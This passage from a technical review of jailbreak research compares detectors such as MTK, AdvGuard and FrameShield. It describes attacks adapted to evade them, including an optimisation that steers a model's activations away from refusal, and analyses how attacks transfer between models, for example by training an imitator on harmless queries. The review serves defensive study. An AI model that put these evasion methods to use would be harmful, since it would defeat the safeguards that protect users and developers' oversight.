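On Llama 2, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks, with a standard deviation of about 0.015 between attacks. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These consistently high results are fairly strong evidence that the attacks share an internal pattern, since the detector could not have learned the pattern from one of them.

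In one test, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. But jailbreaks are rare in most real traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 98% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. A developer could use MTK to select prompts for a second check, but blocking every prompt it flags would be impractical.

Zhang and colleagues also classified 19 earlier detectors by the failures they address. They credit nine, including Constitutional Classifiers, with covering both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Of the other ten, they judge that nine cover only competing objectives and one covers only mismatched generalisation. Because they developed a rival method, their classification is better read as a list of gaps to test than as measurements.

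*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) presents FrameShield, a detector that flags prompts with an unusual framing, meaning the way a prompt presents its request. The researchers collect pairs of prompts with the same goal in different framings, and pairs with different goals in the same framing. They use these pairs to train a small network to split a model's activations into one representation of the goal and another of the framing.

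This method suits persona, fiction and persuasion attacks, which keep the goal and change its presentation. It may transfer well among them, even when their wording differs. It is not designed for meaningless suffixes, which the researchers treat as a separate problem. It may also raise false alarms, because harmless requests can have unusual framing too. For example, a novelist might put an innocent question into the same kind of scene that an attacker uses. The researchers report that it detects attacks better than existing methods on several model families.

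### When left-out families resemble each other

The most impressive result on held-out families comes from a neighbouring problem, the theft of system prompts. Companies often put confidential instructions in the system prompt, and an attacker may try to make the model reveal them. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a detector called AdvGuard that examines a whole session:

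1. A text classifier checks each prompt and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining prompt to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Related prompts gradually form a cluster.
3. Once a cluster has at least 30 prompts, a statistical test checks whether its links are unusually numerous and strong.
4. If they are, a small neural network classifies the cluster by the strength of the links and by which links meet at the same prompt.

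The researchers tested the detector by leaving out each of four attack families in turn. On average, it caught 99.98% of attack clusters from the omitted family, with no false alarms.

This result probably reflects a real pattern. The network in the last step receives only similarities between prompts, not their words, so it can't depend on a particular phrase. All four families produce many related prompts, through paraphrasing, automated search, random mutation or a trained attacking model. An attack that sends many versions of one request will tend to form a large cluster, whatever its wording.

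But leaving out one such tool doesn't remove the pattern from training, because the other three produce it too. The test therefore shows that the detector recognises repeated probing by an unfamiliar tool, but not that it would recognise a different way of stealing the prompt. An attacker who succeeds within a few messages never builds a large enough cluster, so only the text classifier can catch the attack. In a separate test, that classifier alone caught 69% of the attacks.

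The held-out test was also easier than the study's main one. It used equal numbers of attack clusters and harmless clusters, while the main test mixed one attacking prompt with nine harmless ones. In the main test, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attacking prompts, even though it had trained on the family under test. It scored higher on the held-out test despite having less relevant training data, which suggests that the difference comes from the test.

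Testing AdvGuard on harmless users who also send many similar prompts, such as someone who asks a chatbot to revise a letter forty times, would show whether it generalises across attacks or only detects that shared habit. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the harmless conversations that Nayan and colleagues tested. However, these conversations averaged only 4 to 12 turns, depending on the collection, so few could have produced a cluster of 30 on their own.

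In a further test on jailbreaks, AdvGuard caught 93.7% of attacks but flagged 10.1% of harmless prompts. A rival detector in the same test flagged 99.1% of harmless prompts and only 11.3% of attacks. That looks more like a mistake in the labels than a bad detector, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

### Attacks designed for the detector

All of these tests use attacks that someone chose without regard to the detector. Zhang and colleagues show how much can change when the attacker knows how it works. HiddenDetect, an earlier detector, first computes a direction $r$ that represents refusal. It flags a prompt if the prompt's activations $h_l$ at certain layers point in a similar direction. The researchers gave GCG a second objective, so that the search looked for a suffix $S$ that minimises

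$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(S) + \lambda \sum_{l} \cos\big(h_l(S),\, r\big).$$

The first term is low when a harmful answer is likely, and the second is low when the activations point away from refusal. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The detector missed nearly all the successful attacks. Against Llama 2, 81% of these attacks succeeded, and 78% both succeeded and escaped detection. On Vicuna, another open model, both figures were 90%.

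MTK still caught an encouraging 85% of the attacks on Vicuna that MTK's developers adapted to it. But ranks change in jumps, which can make gradients unreliable for an attacker, as the thresholds in Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers did. Before anyone relies on the 85%, someone other than the developers should test MTK with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

AttentionSwitch also lost some of its protection. The table compares ordinary attacks with attacks the researchers ran directly against the defended models. Both columns show the published rates for training on plain requests, averaged over five models.

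| Attack | Ordinary version rejected | Adapted version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 93.8% | 81.5% |

Adapting the attacks multiplied the share that got through by about 2.5 for GCG and 3 for PAIR. One of the five models, DeepSeek 7B, rejected 92.8% of ordinary GCG attacks but only 71.5% of adapted ones. The defence still helped in every case, but less than it had appeared to in tests with ordinary attacks.

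Nasr and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale. Published defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations often failed against attacks adapted to them. Kramár and colleagues cite that work to support the view that reliable protection against adaptive attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and they acknowledge that their own probes do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Zhu and colleagues used automated search to find prompts that evaded the filters Anthropic had deployed.

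A fixed test set can therefore show that a detector is weak, but not that it is strong. The held-out test is a useful first step because it is easy to run and many detectors may fail it. After that, the tester needs to attack the detector directly, with at least as many attempts as a determined attacker could make.

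## When an attack found on one model works on another

To adapt an attack to a particular defence, an attacker needs many attempts against it or access to its inner workings. An attacker who has neither can develop the attack on an open model and hope that it works on the real target too. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the same word for two other things:

| Transfer across | What changes | Example |
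|---|---|---|
| Requests | The question | A suffix found for the lemon-cake question also gets an answer about brownies |
| Models | The model | A lemon-cake prompt that worked on one chatbot works on another |
| Input types | The medium | A pastry-chef prompt that worked as typed text also works as a picture of that text |

An attack that works for many kinds of harmful request on one model may still fail on other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) describes images that made a model answer many kinds of harmful request but had almost no effect on other models.

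Suffixes optimised for one request vary in how well they work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines over 1,000 GCG suffixes, each optimised for a single request to Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

### Measuring transfer between models

To test transfer between models, a researcher finds an attack $\tau_A$ on a source model $A$ and applies it unchanged to a target model $B$. Two comparisons help to interpret the result. One is with plain requests, some of which the target may answer anyway. The other is with an attack $\tau_B$ made for the target:

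$$\text{Gain} = \text{ASR}_B(\tau_A) - \text{ASR}_B(\text{no attack}), \qquad \text{Retention} = \frac{\text{ASR}_B(\tau_A)}{\text{ASR}_B(\tau_B)}.$$

Suppose a suffix succeeds on 60% of requests to its source model and 9% of requests to the target. If a suffix made for the target also succeeds on 60% of requests there, the original suffix has transferred badly. If a suffix made for the target succeeds on only 12%, retention is 75% (9/12), and the target is hard to attack with suffixes.

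### Optimised suffixes since 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, made transfer between language models famous. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then used them against commercial models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase in harmful answers of around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2 for suffixes found on a Vicuna model. Zou and colleagues counted successes by matching phrases, which can overstate the number of successes.

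Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether GCG suffixes transfer between models, using 13 open models and a trained classifier to judge the responses. They ran GCG three times on each of three sets of source models that had worked for Zou and colleagues. They tested the suffixes on the same requests used in the search, so a change of request couldn't explain a failure. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain in attack success was zero.

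The most resistant models had all gone through preference learning for safety. Models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone were much easier to attack, even though several refused most plain requests. Most suffixes found on these models also worked on new requests from other test sets.

Some of the failures had little to do with transfer, because the suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 result on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They don't rule out suffixes that transfer to models trained with preference learning, but they conclude that transferable suffixes are hard to find reliably with GCG.

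*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with suffixes meant to work on many tasks succeeding 7.7% of the time.

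The study concludes that such suffixes mostly work within one model family. The results fit that conclusion, but GPT-5 may also resist suffixes in general. Outside researchers can't test this by running GCG on GPT-5 because its weights aren't public.

### Images that work on one model only

A vision-language model takes text and images as input. In most of the models Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, a vision network turns the image into numbers, and a small connector converts these into a form a language model can use. The researchers used gradients to find an image that made harmful answers likely whatever request came with it.

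Images optimised to jailbreak one model always succeeded on that model, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but they did not work on other models, even ones with the same vision network or language model. Optimising an image on eight models at once produced one that worked on all eight but not on any model outside the group.

The researchers then tried targets that were nearly copies of the attacked model. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the answers were:

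| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | – | About 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | About 15% | 40% to 60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |

An image did not transfer at all to a model that had the same starting point but that the researchers had trained in two stages instead of one. An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target at once worked at nearly full strength against the target, unless the target was the two-stage model. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial system. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable images, and their results cover images found by gradient search, not pictures of readable text.

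Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why text attacks can transfer when these images don't. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ turns that into an output. A second network stores the same information differently:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w,$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Since $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, the two networks always give the same output, and any change to the input affects both equally. But an attacker who adds $\delta$ directly to the representation changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$.

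If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to backfire on the second network as to work. For the best attack on the first network, the size of the effect on the second is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times that on the first, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 1.2%.

On this account, text is an input that language models share, whereas an image reaches the language model through a connector and acts more like a change to its internal representation. Gupta and colleagues tested this by optimising text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and trying them on 14 others from the same collection. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model. Some image attacks also transferred, but only between models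 whose representations after the connector were closely aligned.

The proof exaggerates the contrast, because real models neither compute the same function nor differ by a random rotation. The range from 0% to 100% shows that attacking through text makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it. Whether an image counts as an input or as a change to the representation is open to interpretation, although the aligned models fit the explanation well.

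### Whether similar models share weaknesses

If alignment matters, the similarity between two models might predict whether attacks transfer between them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured a prompt's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten answers, and its success on the target model by its best score.

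To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest internal representations in each model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, then

$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

Comparing models by which prompts are neighbours in their representations avoids the problem of rotation, because rotating the representations doesn't change the neighbours. An attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on another fairly well when the two models were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar.

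The researchers then made models more similar on purpose by training a source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on the source model's own refusals of harmful ones. When Qwen-2.5 14B was trained to imitate Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the target, as did new GCG suffixes optimised on the imitator. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on a commercial model by asking it only harmless questions.

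This may help to explain the 2023 results, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. It is also better evidence than a correlation, but Angell and colleagues measured transfer only for prompts above a set strength on the source model. If imitation made the source model harder to attack, fewer and better prompts would pass that threshold, and transfer would seem to improve even if similarity had no effect.

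Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, compared models' representations of harmful prompts and measured how often GCG suffixes transferred between the models. Within a model family, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share slightly fewer attacks. Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively between them. The researchers interpret their results as evidence that shared representations cause transfer, but only the results within families support this.

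The two studies may be compatible because they measured different things. Angell and colleagues tested whether the attacks that worked best on one model were also the ones that worked on the other, which depends little on how often the target resists. Wertheizer and colleagues measured the success rate, which depends much more on the target's resistance. Similarity between models could predict which attacks transfer, while differences in safety training between model families could determine how many succeed.

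### Attacks aimed at meaning

GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with one exact phrase of agreement. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* that these suffixes transfer badly because aiming for an exact phrase produces gibberish that depends on quirks of the source model, whereas readable text should mean roughly the same to any model. Their search extends a prompt a few tokens at a time, keeps it readable and accepts any answer with the intended harmful meaning.

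The paper reports an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models, which measures the attack's overall strength, not its transfer rate. It describes transfer as strong and derives a bound under which readable prompts carry over between models. The argument is plausible, but if a prompt's intent is clear to every model, every model could also learn to refuse it.

The selector that Zymet and colleagues trained to choose requests and tactics provides a test with readable prompts. Bugnot and colleagues had found no pair of operators that gained on all three of their models, so a selector trained on one model might have been useless on another. It wasn't:

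| Trained on | Used on | Exploration | Random choice | Transferred selector | Selector trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | Less | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | More | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | Less | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | More | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |

With less exploration, retention was 98% in one direction and 56% in the other. These figures somewhat overstate how well selectors transfer, because the transferred selector had finished learning before the test. The selector trained on the target started untrained, and its early failures count towards its average. This probably explains how a transferred selector could beat one trained on the target.

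Mixtral wrote new prompts for each target, so the transfer was in how attacks were chosen. That way of choosing may have favoured topics that models answer readily, or topics that the judge mislabels, since both targets had the same judge. Either preference could carry over even if Mistral and Llama are vulnerable to different tactics. A test with a fixed list of requests and a different judge would separate these possibilities.

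### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

A defender can use similarity between models too. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied 82 models from 24 providers. They compared the models' answers instead of their internal representations, so the method also works on closed models. They sent every model the same $m$ prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. If $\mu_i$ contains the average answers of model $i$, the distance between two models is

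$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j\rVert.$$

They first used these distances to predict how susceptible a new model is to jailbreaks from known results for similar models. They had enough data for 79 models and 2,622 attack prompts. Harmless prompts worked about as well for these predictions as most categories of harmful ones.

The best-known result is that 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full test, were enough to identify the most susceptible quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method would score 1. But the method gave 84% of the weight to the 50 prompts' success rate on the new model itself, and only the rest to the prediction from similar models. Similarity helped most when there were very few prompts. With five, the prediction from similar models scored 0.67 by itself, compared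 with 0.59 for the new model's own results.

Helm and colleagues then tested whether a model can borrow a defence. The defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples and kept the one that worked best, then gave these examples to other models. They compared two ways of choosing which model to borrow from, on 30 targets:

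| Defence borrowed from | Reduction in attack success, phrase matching | Reduction, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| A random model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| The model with the most similar answers | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |

The paper's headline advantage of 4.1 percentage points comes from scoring by phrase matching, and it shrinks to 0.9 points with the language-model judge. Both differences are statistically significant, but the smaller one loses significance under some other reasonable ways of calculating distance. Choosing by similarity beat choosing by provider on 14 targets, lost on 8 and tied on 8. Its wins were usually much larger than its losses, so it seems a sensible rule if the distances are already available.

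Borrowing from a similar model may matter less than finding a good example. On 15 targets that received all the borrowed defences, the most similar model's example reduced attack success by 27.6 points when judged by phrase matching, while giving every target the single best example reduced it by 28.2 points. A developer wouldn't know the best example in advance, but could probably find a good one by testing on a few varied models. Defences from three representative models achieved 93% of the reduction available from all 23, and 99% with the other judge.

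The defence also makes models answer fewer harmless prompts. When the 23 models used their own best examples, the share they answered fell from 73% to 41% under phrase matching and from 68% to 47% under the language-model judge. This roughly cancelled out the reduction in harmful answers. Choosing by similarity did not noticeably change this drop, so the same method might be more useful with a defence that causes fewer refusals.

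### Why failed transfer is not robustness

Attack transfer concerns one attack on different models. Robustness transfer concerns one defended model and different attacks. The invented success rates below show why one can't stand in for the other:

| | Suffix found on model A | Persona prompt found on model A |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model A, trained to resist suffixes | 5% | 48% |
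| Model B | 4% | 45% |

The persona prompt transfers to model B, but the suffix doesn't. Training model A on suffixes protects it from suffixes but hardly at all from the persona prompt. A better defence could bring that 48% down to 8% without changing model B's results.

The 4% success rate on model B does not show that the model is robust, because a suffix optimised on model B itself might succeed 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern with images. They jailbroke every model they attacked directly, but almost none of the images worked when transferred to other models. A developer who tests a model only with attacks found on other models could easily miss such a weakness.

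The two questions might still have a common answer if different attacks exploit the same representations, shared across models. Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence on this idea without using any attacks in training. They trained a small addition to a model's weights to move the model's representations of 30 harmful requests away from those of another model. Other terms in the training objective steered the model towards refusal and preserved its normal answers.

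After the defence, transferred suffixes succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five models. Before it, they had succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 7.7 percentage points on one test, but by 12.8 points for Vicuna-7B on another. The researchers also ran five kinds of attack directly on the defended models, and the success rate fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model. But TAP, which rewrites the request in fluent language, still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 50%. Attacks on the embeddings succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models.
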